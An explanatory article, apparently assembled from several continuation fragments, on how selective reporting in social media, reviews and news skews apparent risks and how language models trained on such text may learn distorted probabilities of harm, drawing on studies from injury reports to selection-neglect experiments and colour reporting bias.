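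The injuries can be serious. The researchers describe a teenage boy who lost his sight immediately when a bead hit his eye. He needed surgery and recovered his vision after several months. They also cite two studies that together report 36 cases of significant eye injury from these beads.

Five of the 125 videos (4%) mentioned injury. That may not be too few, because nobody knows how many people fired these guns without hurting anyone. If one session in a thousand caused an injury, mentioning injury in 4% of videos would exaggerate the danger. But the missing warnings do show that viewers learned little about what could go wrong.

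Sellers were active here too, since representatives of the toy guns' makers posted 27% of the videos. But ordinary people posted 70%, and most of them probably had nothing to sell. They were showing friends a game, and over half of the videos had a cheerful tone. TikTok's removal of videos may also have shaped the sample. People often misspell hashtags to get past TikTok's safety blocks, so the researchers searched for misspelled tags, but they couldn't count the videos that TikTok had already taken down.

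Hospital records have the opposite bias. In the "Superman challenge", friends throw someone forwards into the air in a flying pose and are supposed to catch them. *High-velocity trauma by social media* (Sennert, Schoof and colleagues, 2026) describes eight children aged 12 to 14 who came to one Hamburg hospital within ten days in December 2024. Five had broken one or both forearms near the wrist, one had rebroken an arm that still had metal nails in it from an earlier fracture, and two had only bruises or grazes. The series includes no uninjured children, because those whose friends caught them had no reason to go to hospital. A model whose only training data on the challenge was this paper would predict that it always ends in injury.

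Bonner and Munro (2026) describe a similar case in *Severe pediatric burn injuries following a social media trend*. A ten-year-old girl suffered serious facial burns from a stress ball that she had frozen and then microwaved, copying a trend that had spread without any warning. *Risky Social Media Challenges* (Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2026) summarises a review by Middelberg and colleagues of more than twenty years of research on such challenges. Many studies recognised injuries and deaths, but very few looked at how to prevent them. The medical literature on challenges is therefore mostly about the harm they cause.

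Language models learn mainly from text, and a successful Superman throw may leave almost none beyond a two-word caption on a ten-second clip. A failed throw can lead to a news article and a medical paper. Sennert and colleagues cite news coverage of the challenge from several countries, including Romania, Israel and Germany. A model's training text could therefore be mostly about the injuries even if TikTok viewers saw mostly successes. By contrast, people who fast successfully often write about it at length.

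Removing videos changes how dangerous a stunt looks only if the removals depend on how the stunt ended. TikTok has reportedly begun to block Superman videos. If its moderators are quicker to remove videos that show graphic injuries, the remaining videos make the stunt look safer than the full set did. None of these studies compared the videos that moderators removed with those they left up.

### Does popularity add to the silence?

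Most of this evidence concerns what people post. Nickel and colleagues studied only top posts, and the multivitamin videos were all widely viewed too, so we can't tell from either sample whether posts that leave out harm become more popular than posts that include it.

The gel-blaster study comes closest to the right comparison. Schneider and colleagues did not select videos for popularity, and views ranged from 6,818 to 51.4 million. The engagement rate (likes, comments and shares divided by views) was 9.2% for videos with safety content and 10.4% for those without. The difference is small and rests on only 15 videos with safety content, and the researchers didn't test whether it could be due to chance. It also concerns goggles, so it tells us little about how viewers respond when somebody gets hurt.

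Popularity also varies with who made the video. In the SSRI study, videos by people without medical credentials averaged about 802,000 views, against 269,000 for those by medical professionals, but the two groups were about equally negative about the drugs. For semaglutide, Song and colleagues found that medical professionals were more popular, with a median of 144 likes for individual professionals and 14.5 for other individuals. If health professionals generally mention harms more often, as physicians did in the posts about medical tests, their popularity on Chinese platforms would make warnings more prominent there.

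Mentioning side effects doesn't seem to have kept semaglutide videos from getting likes, either. Of the three platforms in that study, TikTok had the most mentions of stomach, liver and gallbladder problems and by far the most likes, with a median of 2,300 per video against 12 on Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The platforms differ in size and audience, so this doesn't show that viewers prefer videos about side effects.

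*Sunscreen is overwhelmingly promoted on TikTok* reports that, among 971 popular videos, those with misinformation drew proportionally more interaction. This suggests that viewers prefer false claims, but not that they prefer happy endings, because misinformation about sunscreen can exaggerate a danger as well as hide one. A false claim that sunscreen is toxic, for example, makes using it look riskier and going without it look safer. In the YouTube and Twitter studies covered by *Is social media a promising global health center for the concussed?*, sensational stories of trauma drew more viewers.

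## Does popularity also favour bad news?

People who get hurt may write less than people who come out well, but readers may prefer accounts of harm. If that preference is strong enough, popular text could make risky actions look more dangerous than they are.

Some of the best evidence about readers' preferences comes from Upworthy, an American website known for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, and the site showed each visitor one at random. Researchers published the records of 32,487 such experiments, which ran from January 2013 to April 2015.

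In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines shown about 205 million times. They registered their hypotheses before seeing this part of the data, then counted positive words, such as "love" and "beautiful", and negative ones, such as "wrong" and "awful". In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%.

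Among negative words, those related to sadness attracted clicks, but those related to fear reduced them, which the researchers hadn't expected. A story about someone who died on a long fast is probably sad, while a warning against trying one is more likely to frighten readers.

*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits et al., 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. A headline with negative-emotion words had about 20% better odds of beating one without them. Positive words had no clear effect. Negative words were far from decisive, since a model using all the features the researchers measured picked the winning headline only 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "I", "me" and "my" helped a headline slightly more than negative words did, so readers may favour first-person writing more than GPT-3's quality filter did.

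Matias (2024), one of the researchers who published the archive, explained that 22% of its tests probably hadn't assigned headlines at random. The likely cause was a cache that stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* gives the number of suspect tests as 7,004. Both teams repeated their analyses without those tests and got nearly identical results.

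The experiments don't show whether readers prefer stories in which someone gets hurt, because all the headlines in a test led to the same story. A gloomier headline might bring more readers to an article about a man whose fast ended in hospital, but it wouldn't change the outcome the article describes. Clicks are also a poor guide to what enters a corpus like WebText, where inclusion depended on links and votes.

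### What people share

Sharing is closer to the signals that developers have used. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) combined 95,282 articles from the Daily Mail, the Guardian, the New York Times and the New York Post with data on 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts. They labelled the articles using a dictionary of emotional words. After adjusting for other differences between articles, they estimated that people shared negative articles 91% more. The increase was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, or 61% on Twitter with retweets included.

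This study was observational, so negative articles may have differed in some other way that made people share them. "Negative" also covers much more than harm. An attack on a politician can count as negative, and negativity increased sharing more when an article was about the other political side. For sports articles, negativity increased sharing in some results and reduced it in others.

Earlier research is mixed too. Watson and colleagues cite a study in which negative titles helped news spread on Reddit, which is relevant to any corpus that starts from Reddit links. But they also cite a Dutch study in which positivity predicted sharing better than negativity, and an older study in which positive New York Times articles were more likely to reach the newspaper's "most emailed" list.

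Even if people share accounts of harm 91% more than other accounts, this might not make up for the harmed people who never write. Dieters with poor results were about 3% as likely to appear in Amazon reviews of the Atkins diet as those with good results. Giving the disappointed reviews 91% more weight would raise that figure to only about 6%.

### What journalists cover

Journalists choose what to cover before readers can share it, and their choices have little to do with how many people die. In *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, Gardiner and Allan describe Calvin Isch's study of 14 causes of death in 823,406 articles from major American outlets between 1999 and 2020. Isch reports in *Death in the news* that the outlets published one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for about every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. Changes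 in the number of deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage. Articles about the more sensational causes were also more negative.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths from 15 causes in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. Terrorism killed 16 people in the United States that year. The article's methods document (Acisu, 2025) describes a check against more than 200 American news sources, which gave similar results. The coverage counts include articles that report no deaths, such as those about the price of insulin.

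Accidents are more relevant here than murder and terrorism, which are not risks people usually choose to take. Accidents made up 7.8% of the deaths and 9.7% of the New York Times coverage, so their coverage was close to proportional overall. Coverage could still vary widely between activities, as it did between plane and motorcycle crashes in Gordon and Van Durme's counts. Acisu's search terms for accidents covered crashes, drowning and fires but nothing specific to climbing or skydiving.

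### Do people believe the coverage?

Psychologists long assumed that coverage like this distorts people's sense of risk. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, who asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimated deaths from dramatic causes such as tornadoes and homicide, which newspapers also covered too much.

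*The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) tested this conclusion on the original 1978 data and on two later studies, one German and one Swiss. It ranked the causes of death by actual deaths, media coverage and people's estimates. Dramatic causes tended to rank too high in media coverage in all three studies, but in people's estimates only in the 1978 data. Across the three studies, the cases people could recall among their own acquaintances predicted their estimates, and media coverage did not.

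The studies were small, with 74, 45 and 85 participants. Rankings can also miss errors of size, since someone who ranks homicide correctly might still think it ten times as common as it is. In the Technical University of Munich's *Risk perception influenced less by media than previously thought*, Pachur stresses that the media can still influence how people see risks. A British study, *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, found that people overestimated injuries, infections and drugs as causes of avoidable death and underestimated cancer and heart disease. Media coverage may be part of the reason, according to the study.

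If Pachur is right, people can check the news against what has happened to those they know. A language model has no acquaintances, so it would have to compare one kind of text with another, such as news reports with mortality statistics. Pachur's results don't show whether any model does this.

### How both biases can be real

The evidence on news is compatible with the evidence that reviews and promotional posts leave out failure and harm, because each kind of text omits something different. A news report of a skydiver's death seldom mentions how many people jumped safely that weekend, while skydivers' own posts describe plenty of safe jumps and may omit many of the bad ones. A corpus that contains both could overstate or understate the danger, depending on the mix.

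The comparisons of news with deaths can't settle which it is, because they compare one cause of death with another. Research comparing failures with successes in the same area of life comes closer to settling it and suggests that even news contains too little failure. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) reports that failure gets less coverage than success and that people underestimate how often it happens in more than 30 areas of life. For example, people think airport security misses one weapon for every five it actually misses.

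Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong*, reports that researchers searched about 2.4 million news articles and found that failures were mentioned less often than they occur. Social media and online reviews showed the same pattern. The researchers also gave people sets of headlines or reviews to read. People's estimates became less accurate when these played down failure and more accurate when they matched the true rate. So people don't always correct for a skewed sample, although Pachur's participants did. Most of the areas studied, which ranged from crime and pollution to breakups and returned purchases, are not dangerous things that a person decides to do.

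### One sport, two errors

An example with invented numbers shows how a single activity, paragliding, can look both more dangerous and safer than it is. Out of 10,000 flights, one kills the pilot, 100 cause an injury such as a sprained ankle, and 9,899 go well. Pilots write posts about one in ten of the flights that go well, which gives about 990 accounts. They write about only one in fifty of the injuries, which gives two accounts, perhaps because a sprained ankle makes a dull story or a bad landing is embarrassing. The death leads to ten news articles.

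| Outcome | Real share of flights | Accounts | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.01% | 10 | 1.0% |
| Injury | 1.0% | 2 | 0.2% |
| No harm | 98.99% | 990 | 98.8% |

Someone who took these accounts at face value would overestimate the chance of death a hundredfold and underestimate the chance of injury fivefold. But they would be roughly right about the chance of any harm, which occurs in 1.2% of the accounts and 1.01% of the flights. Someone deciding whether to take up paragliding needs to know both risks, but a researcher who asked a model only how often the sport "goes wrong" could find it accurate even if it was badly mistaken about each.

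Part of the error comes from counting ten articles about one death as ten deaths. If a developer merged those articles into one, the text would still make death look about ten times as likely as it is.

Small changes to the assumptions can reverse parts of this result. If pilots wrote about a fifth of their injuries, as they might on a safety forum, injuries would be overrepresented in the accounts too. If no newspaper covered the death, the accounts would include no deaths.

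### Sorting risks by the likely error

Whether models underestimate or overestimate a danger probably depends on the kind of risk. The grouping below is a hypothesis, since no study seems to have sorted risks this way and measured how often texts about each group report harm.

| Kind of risk | Example | Likely impression from popular text | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and dramatic | A fatal fall while climbing | Too dangerous | Journalists report it and readers share the story |
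| Delayed and invisible | Smoking | Too safe | People describe the action years before the harm appears |
| Embarrassing | Gambling with savings | Too safe | People who lose keep quiet |
| Commercially promoted | A full-body scan for a healthy person | Too safe | Sellers write many of the accounts |

The coverage studies show that news outlets give some sudden deaths far too much attention, but not that text exaggerates the chance of dying on any one climb.

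The evidence on whether the media neglect slow harms is mixed. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) found that tobacco received the least media attention of the causes it compared in one large news database, although tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths in 2017. Motor vehicles caused under 1% of deaths but received almost six times as much attention. However, poor diet, which also harms people slowly, received the most attention. Language models may also learn the danger of smoking easily, because so many health websites state it outright. They seem more likely to underestimate a slow harm that nobody has measured.

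*Hidden failures* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2020) reports five studies with 1,238 participants, in which people shared their failures less than their successes, even when the failures contained more useful information. Teachers did the same with experiences from their work. People may be similarly reluctant to share injuries that were their own fault, though that goes beyond these findings. The reluctance can also fade. Kara-Yakoubian reports that people usually underestimate failure, but that this tendency weakened or reversed for sexual misconduct after the #MeToo movement made it easier to talk about. Text about a risk could therefore become less optimistic as the shame around it fades.

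The evidence is most direct for commercial promotion, because posts about medical tests mentioned harms much less often when the account had a clear financial interest. But some sellers profit from fear. A burglar alarm company gains if people overestimate the risk of burglary, and a clinic that sells scans has reason to exaggerate the danger of going without one. Promotion probably makes the product look too safe, and may make going without it look too dangerous.

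Many risks belong to more than one of these groups. Clinics advertise cheap cosmetic surgery abroad, patients with bad results may be ashamed to talk about them, and the death of a young patient can become national news. Popular text about this surgery would probably exaggerate the risk of death and understate the risk of infection or a second operation.

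## How far can selective reporting move a learned probability?

A risk looks smaller than it is when people who got hurt stay silent, but it can look larger when readers prefer bad news. We can use simple arithmetic to calculate how much these tendencies matter, separately and together.

Suppose a fraction p of the episodes of some risky action end in harm. A harmful episode has a chance h of reaching the corpus as a written account, and a harmless one has a chance n. Out of N episodes, the corpus then receives about N × p × h harmful accounts and N × (1 − p) × n harmless ones. Dividing the first number by the second gives

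odds of harm in the corpus = p/(1 − p) × h/n.

The apparent odds of harm are the true odds multiplied by the selection ratio. Odds count harmful cases per harmless case, so a rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With a selection ratio of 0.25, a rare harm looks about a quarter as common as it is. The same ratio reduces the apparent rate of a common harm by a smaller proportion. For example, a true rate of 50% looks like 20%.

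An account has to get through several stages to reach a model. Somebody must post it, it must spread (if developers select by popularity), and it must pass the corpus filter. The chance of getting through all three is the product of the chances at each stage, counting only the accounts that got that far. The selection ratio is therefore a product too:

selection ratio = posting ratio × spreading ratio × filter ratio.

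Each ratio is the chance that a harmful account passes a stage divided by the chance that a harmless one does. A stage that favors harmless accounts can cancel one that favors harmful accounts, and two stages that mildly favor the same kind can together favor it strongly.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people try a long fast and 100 of them are harmed. Of those harmed, 10% post about the fast, compared with 40% of the others. Only popular posts reach the corpus, and 5% of the posts by unharmed people become popular enough. The table shows two possible percentages for the posts by harmed people.

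| Stage | Harmful | Harmless | Selection ratio so far | Apparent rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 900 | 1 | 10% |
| Posted | 10 | 360 | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| Kept, if 30% of harmful posts become popular | 3 | 18 | 1.5 | 14.3% |
| Kept, if 2.5% of harmful posts become popular | 0.25 | 18 | 0.125 | 1.4% |

A quarter of a post is an average over many such groups of 1,000. The same fasts and the same posts can produce a corpus that overstates the danger by almost half or understates it sevenfold, depending only on what readers like.

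Readers would have to favour posts reporting harm by a factor of four to offset the underreporting in this example. The preference for negative news that Watson and colleagues found, a factor of 1.91, would raise the apparent rate only from 2.7% to about 5%, even if it carried over to posts about fasting.

If a filter keeps equal shares of the posts that report harm and the posts that don't, it won't change the learned probability of harm. But a filter can change that probability even if outcomes aren't among its criteria. For example, if it selects long posts, and people who ended up in hospital write longer ones, it will keep a larger share of the posts that report harm.

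The formula counts each episode at most once. If several people write about the same episode, h and n become the average number of accounts per episode. In the paragliding example, there were ten articles for every death and one post for every ten safe flights, so the ratio is 100.

### What real selection ratios look like

Measuring a posting ratio requires knowing something about the people who didn't post. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, did this for eBay, where buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale. They had data on 51,062 rare coin auctions from 2002, including 6,026 in which neither side left a comment. They assumed that traders either reported honestly or stayed silent, then estimated the satisfaction rates and posting rates that best fit how often each combination of comments and silence occurred.

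About 99% of buyers' comments were positive, but the researchers estimated that only 81.5% of buyers were satisfied, or 78.9% with a more detailed version of their model. Satisfied buyers left feedback 82% of the time, mildly dissatisfied buyers 1.7% of the time and very dissatisfied buyers 41% of the time. The last figure is rough, with a 95% interval from 22% to 77%. Relative to satisfied buyers, the selection ratio was about 0.02 for mildly dissatisfied buyers and 0.5 for very dissatisfied ones.

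On eBay, traders left nearly all minor disappointments and about half of the serious ones unreported, so silence doesn't simply increase with the size of the harm. EBay traders had a special reason to keep quiet, because the other side could retaliate with a bad rating. But a buyer whose coin never arrived could still report it, unlike someone who died.

The next table applies these ratios, and two others, to a harm with a true rate of 1% or 10%. The Atkins figure comes from the Amazon reviews and trial results that de Barra and colleagues compared.

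| Selection ratio | Where it comes from | Apparent rate if the truth is 1% | Apparent rate if the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Mild dissatisfaction on eBay | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 0.03 | Poor results on the Atkins diet | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | Posting stage of the fasting example | 0.25% | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | Severe dissatisfaction on eBay | 0.5% | 5.3% |

Selective reporting could in principle make a danger look fifty times rarer than it is. But none of the three measured ratios concerns physical injury, and the ratio for serious complaints is much closer to 1 than the other two.

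A corpus's selection ratio can't be worked out from the corpus alone. An apparent rate of 2.7% fits a true rate of 10% with a ratio of 0.25, but it fits a true rate of 2.7% with a ratio of 1 just as well. More text of the same kind only makes the estimate of the apparent rate more precise. Dellarocas and Wood could separate the true rate from the ratio because they could count the sales that received no feedback, but nobody has a count of the people who fasted for ten days and wrote nothing about it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of chatbots, and its method also needs outside information about roughly how often users click thumbs-up and how much more often they click thumbs-down.

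Biased feedback can still be useful for comparisons. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) calibrated a model of eBay buyers to the company's data. In their model, the chance of correctly predicting a seller's type was above 95% after 25 transactions, despite the biased ratings. Similarly, if the selection ratio were the same for every risky activity, a language model could rank risks correctly while understating them all. If the ratio varies between activities, the ranking can also be wrong, as it was in the model of treatment reputations by de Barra and colleagues.

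### Learning only from people who went ahead

Selection can begin before anybody is hurt or writes anything, because people choose whether to take the risk. *Investment Strategy and Selection Bias* (Jehiel, 2018) presents a mathematical model of investors who learn only from projects that somebody carried out.

Each investor in the model has one project and a rough impression of how promising it is. Two investors can have different impressions of the same project because they notice different things about it. Projects that make a better impression tend to have better returns, but the investors don't know how strong the relationship is. So an investor finds past projects that give the same impression as the new one, averages their returns, and goes ahead if the average is higher than the cost. Projects that everyone turned down leave no record, and the investor doesn't adjust for their absence.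 Economists use the term "selection neglect" for this mistake of treating a selected sample as if it were the whole population.

Jehiel illustrates the result with people deciding whether to open a business. Half of all possible businesses are lucrative and half are poor. A lucrative business is equally likely to look good or medium, and a poor one is equally likely to look medium or bad. A business that looks medium therefore has a 50% chance of being lucrative, which is too low to justify the cost of opening it.

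Well-informed investors open only the businesses that look good to them, so every existing business is profitable. A newcomer studying these businesses notices different things from the founders, and half the businesses look medium to the newcomer. Because all of those are profitable too, the newcomer concludes that businesses that look medium always succeed, and opens one.

If all investors reason like the newcomer, and the cost isn't too high, they open every business that looks good or medium. Half of the poor businesses now open too, and their failures become part of the record. Among the existing businesses that look medium to the next newcomer, two thirds are lucrative. The true share is one half, so this is still too optimistic, but it is closer than before. In the formula, the selection ratio of poor businesses to lucrative ones has risen from 0 to 0.5.

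Better-informed people avoid bad projects and so leave fewer failures for others to learn from, which makes the problem worse. Jehiel proves that, under the model's assumptions, investors who rely on past projects are never too pessimistic and can only become more inclined to invest as the share of well-informed investors grows.

Climbing without a rope may be similar. If most people who do it are experts who know when to stay on the ground, their record will contain few falls, and a beginner who relies on it will learn the risk for experts rather than for beginners. Honest online accounts of every climb wouldn't fix this, because they would still leave out the climbs that experts wisely declined.

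The bias disappears if everybody forms the same impression of a project, because the past projects that look medium to a newcomer then also looked medium to the people who took them on. It can also reverse. In one of Jehiel's examples, better impressions don't reliably go with better returns, and investors invest too little. Jehiel also cites research on poor neighbourhoods, where successful children tend to move away, so people who judge schooling by the neighbours who stayed will undervalue it.

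### Do people correct for selection?

Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, tested the model in two experiments. In the first, 192 people in Berlin played an investment game in groups of three. Each project consisted of three ten-sided dice and succeeded if the dice added up to at least 22. Players saw one of the dice before deciding whether to invest. In the later rounds, investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40.

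If the visible die shows s, the chance of success is (s² − s)/200, which is 36% for a nine and 28% for an eight. An investment breaks even at about 29%, so a player maximizing the average payoff should invest only on a nine or a ten.

Players also saw the results of earlier projects, but only those in which the other two members of their group had invested. Those two members had looked at different dice and had tended to invest when those dice were high. If everyone treated these records as representative, projects with a six on the visible die would appear to succeed 30% of the time, rather than the true 15%, and players would invest whenever that die showed six or more.

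The researchers compared this situation with three variations. The table shows the share of die values on which players chose to invest in the last five rounds. The best strategy would be to invest on 20% of them.

| What players saw | Share of die values |
|---|---|
| All of the others' projects, including those they declined | 28% |
| Only projects in which the others invested | 36% |
| The same, but one of the others was a computer that invested only in successes | 42% |
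| Only projects in which the others invested, but all three players saw the same die | 29% |

The differences match Jehiel's predictions. Hiding the declined projects increased investment, adding a perfectly informed player increased it further, and giving everyone the same information removed nearly all the effect. Players invested too much even when they saw every project, so selection neglect explains only part of the excess. They also didn't need the records, because the researchers had told them how the dice worked. Players without that explanation invested even more.

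In the second experiment, run online, each person made one set of investment choices and then chose in two similar sets of lotteries with stated odds. One set used the correct chances of success, and the other used the chances implied by the selected records. Comparing a person's choices across the three tasks shows which odds they seemed to believe when investing, regardless of their taste for risk.

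In the main version, only six of 202 people (3.0%) clearly corrected for selection in full, investing exactly as they did at the correct odds and less than they did at the odds from the selected records. Another 5.9% invested equally often in all three tasks, so their choices don't show which odds they believed. About 80% invested more than they did at the correct odds, including 47% who invested exactly as they did at the odds from the selected records. A simpler game with two dice reduced the error without removing it. Barron and colleagues also tried leading questions and an extra table showing how many projects earlier players had invested in, but neither helped.

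In *Endogenous sample selection*, Esponda and Vespa (2018) gave people far more practice and no description of the odds. Each of 134 people in New York played 100 rounds, voting for either a risky project or a safe one. Two computers also voted, and the majority decided. Players learned whether the risky project was good if it won the vote, but not if it lost. The risky project was good 25% of the time. For 66 of the players, the computers always voted for it when it was good and a third of the time when it was bad. Bad projects were therefore about 27% as likely as good ones to appear in these players' records, close to the ratio of 0.25 in the fasting example.

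In those records, the risky project was good 56.1% of the time. The players estimated the true chance at 48.4% on average, but the project had been good in 25.6% of rounds. The other 68 players had unskewed records because their computers voted at random, and they estimated 30.6% when the true chance was 25%. People read their data fairly well but mostly didn't correct for how it had been selected.

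The players could have solved the problem without difficult mathematics. The risky project turned out to be bad in every round where a player's own vote had decided the outcome, so the best strategy was never to vote for it. Only three of the 66 players explained this correctly. The others still made some allowance, since the typical player gave rounds decided by their own vote between four and five times as much weight as other rounds. Their stated beliefs were about a quarter of the way from the figure in the records to the truth.

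Barron and colleagues point out that neglecting selection can make people pessimistic, rather than optimistic, when they learn from those who made a harmful choice, such as smoking or taking drugs. One possible reason is that drug users often have other problems, so their lives go worse than drugs alone would make them. Barron and colleagues also discuss Enke's *What you see is all there is* (2020), an experiment on people whose news mostly agrees with what they already think, in which neglecting selection drove people's opinions apart.

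### Is a language model in the same position?

In one respect a base model is worse placed than any of these players, because training rewards it for matching the record. Suppose that a share q of the accounts of long fasts in the corpus end in harm, and that the model gives such an ending a probability r. Its average penalty in training for these endings is

−q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r),

which is lowest when r = q. The true rate p doesn't appear in this expression at all. A player who invests too often at least loses money. A base model that underestimates the danger of fasting loses nothing, as long as the accounts it trains on underestimate it too.

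The self-correction in Jehiel's model may also be weaker for text. Overly optimistic investors take on bad projects, and the failures are recorded. If people are too optimistic about fasting, more of them get hurt, but their injuries add little to the corpus unless they write about them.

The analogy also fails because a model is trained on much more than personal accounts. Its corpus includes warnings, accident statistics and medical reviews that give a rate directly. It also includes discussions of selection itself, such as articles about survivorship bias and probably some of the research in this section. If the accounts of fasts suggest a 2.7% chance of harm and a medical review gives 10%, a model that averaged the two would estimate about 6%. Nobody has measured how much weight real models give to each kind of source in a case like this.

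The players in Berlin knew the rules of the dice, which were enough to work out the right answer, but on average they still followed the records too closely. They were people playing a short game, so we shouldn't assume that language models share this weakness.

Some evidence suggests that models can learn which sources to trust. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave a small model further training on definitions linking invented names to famous people. Each definition carried one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and those with the second never did. When the model was then trained on new definitions with no related questions and answers, it learned more from those with the first tag. The difference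 was small but larger in bigger models.

The result comes from artificial data and models that are very small by current standards, so it shows only that such learning is possible. It also depended on the training text containing answers that exposed the bad source. For fasting, the equivalent would be plenty of text in which forum posts appear to conflict with measured rates of harm.

Even then, correcting for selection is different from discounting false statements, which a model can learn to do with the false definitions that carried the second tag. The forum posts may all be true, so a model would have to believe each one and still conclude that the posts as a group leave people out.

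## Do models repeat the frequencies in their training text?

Training rewards a base model for matching its text, but we can't tell from this alone how the model will answer a question about the world. To find out, researchers need to compare how often text mentions something, how often it really happens, and what the model answers. No study seems to have made this comparison for the harm that follows a risky action. The closest comparisons concern diseases, the colours of objects and everyday events.

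### Who gets which disease

*Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial and ethnic groups and for genders in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte English training corpus. The study then used language models to score sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually from a particular group, in ten different wordings, and ranked the groups by each model's scores. For 15 of the diseases, an American health survey supplied the real rates in most of the groups.

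Two families of models in the study, Pythia and Mamba, were trained only on the Pile, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with the exact text they had learned from. The researchers write in the introduction that the models' scores align with the corpus, but the results only partly support this. In the corpus, White people were the group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases. The models often ranked Black people first, and the researchers call the agreement on the top group "generally poor". Pacific Islanders came last in both the corpus and the models' rankings. Indigenous people were usually second from last in the corpus, but the models usually ranked Hispanic people there.

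The models' rankings had almost no relation to real disease rates, regardless of model size. In most cases they were closer to the Pile than to reality, especially for gender. Larger models followed the Pile's gender pattern less closely than smaller ones did, but they were no more accurate. The rankings matched the Pile no better for diseases it mentioned often than for those it mentioned less.

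The researchers also tested widely used models such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They measured how closely the models' rankings matched the real rates using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed. No model scored above 0.35, and the median was −0.05. Neither post-training nor further training on medical text brought the models closer to the real rates. Llama 2 and Mistral models tended to rank Black people first in English and Spanish, and white people first in Chinese and French. American disease rates don't depend on the language of the question, so at least some of these rankings must be wrong.

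But the test may understate what the models had learned. The survey figures are rates within each group, while the test sentences are about who the patients usually are. If a disease is twice as common among Indigenous Americans as among white Americans, most patients will still be white, because the white population is much larger. A model that reflected this would score badly. The counts are also rough, because the researchers had no practical way to separate "white" as a description of people from phrases such as "white blood cells".

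*Cross-Care* gives moderate evidence that training text influences a model's associations, and good evidence that the influence is not simple copying. The study deliberately did not ask models for rates, so it doesn't show what rates they would give. It also counts only which words appear together, which is closer to measuring how much attention a subject gets than how often harm occurs.

### Why bananas are green in books

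Writers rarely mention that a banana is yellow, because readers already assume it. In the Google Books collection, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Colour is a convenient test of reporting bias because it's easy to check what colour things really are.

Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of 11 colours. They then gave 14 small models (all versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT) sentences to complete, such as "Most bananas are". The models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.63 with phrase counts from Google Books and only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements.

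On average, the models fitted people's judgements slightly worse than the raw counts did. The researchers put this amplification of the bias at 5.2% for objects with one typical colour and 6.3% for objects with a few. They found none for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts and cars. The best version of RoBERTa, however, fitted people's judgements a little better than the counts did.

Much larger models did better on the same test. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested T5, GPT-3 and PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest PaLM model gave the right answer 64.9% of the time, compared with 36.3% for choosing the colour that appears most often with each object in Google Books. On objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model was right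 82.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the book counts.

The models' performance depended on how the researchers prompted them. The table shows results for all 521 objects, first with no examples in the prompt and then with five solved examples.

| Model | Examples | Right colour | Correlation with people | Correlation with Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 0 | 29.6% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
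| PaLM, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 43.8% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 0 | 42.6% | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 5 | 64.9% | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 0 | 55.5% | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters | 5 | 63.1% | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Without examples, even the largest models' answers were closer to the frequencies in the books than to people's judgements. With five examples, their answers were closer to people's judgements. The models had probably already learned the colours, since five examples seem unlikely to have taught them the colours of hundreds of other objects. The examples probably made it clear that the task was about typical colours rather than likely phrases.

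Liu and colleagues note that Google Books isn't the text these models trained on, and that the counts cover only colours written directly before an object. A longer passage might explain that bananas turn yellow as they ripen, and a large model could learn from that. A model could also answer correctly by learning how people use the word "most", if writers rarely say that "most bananas are green".

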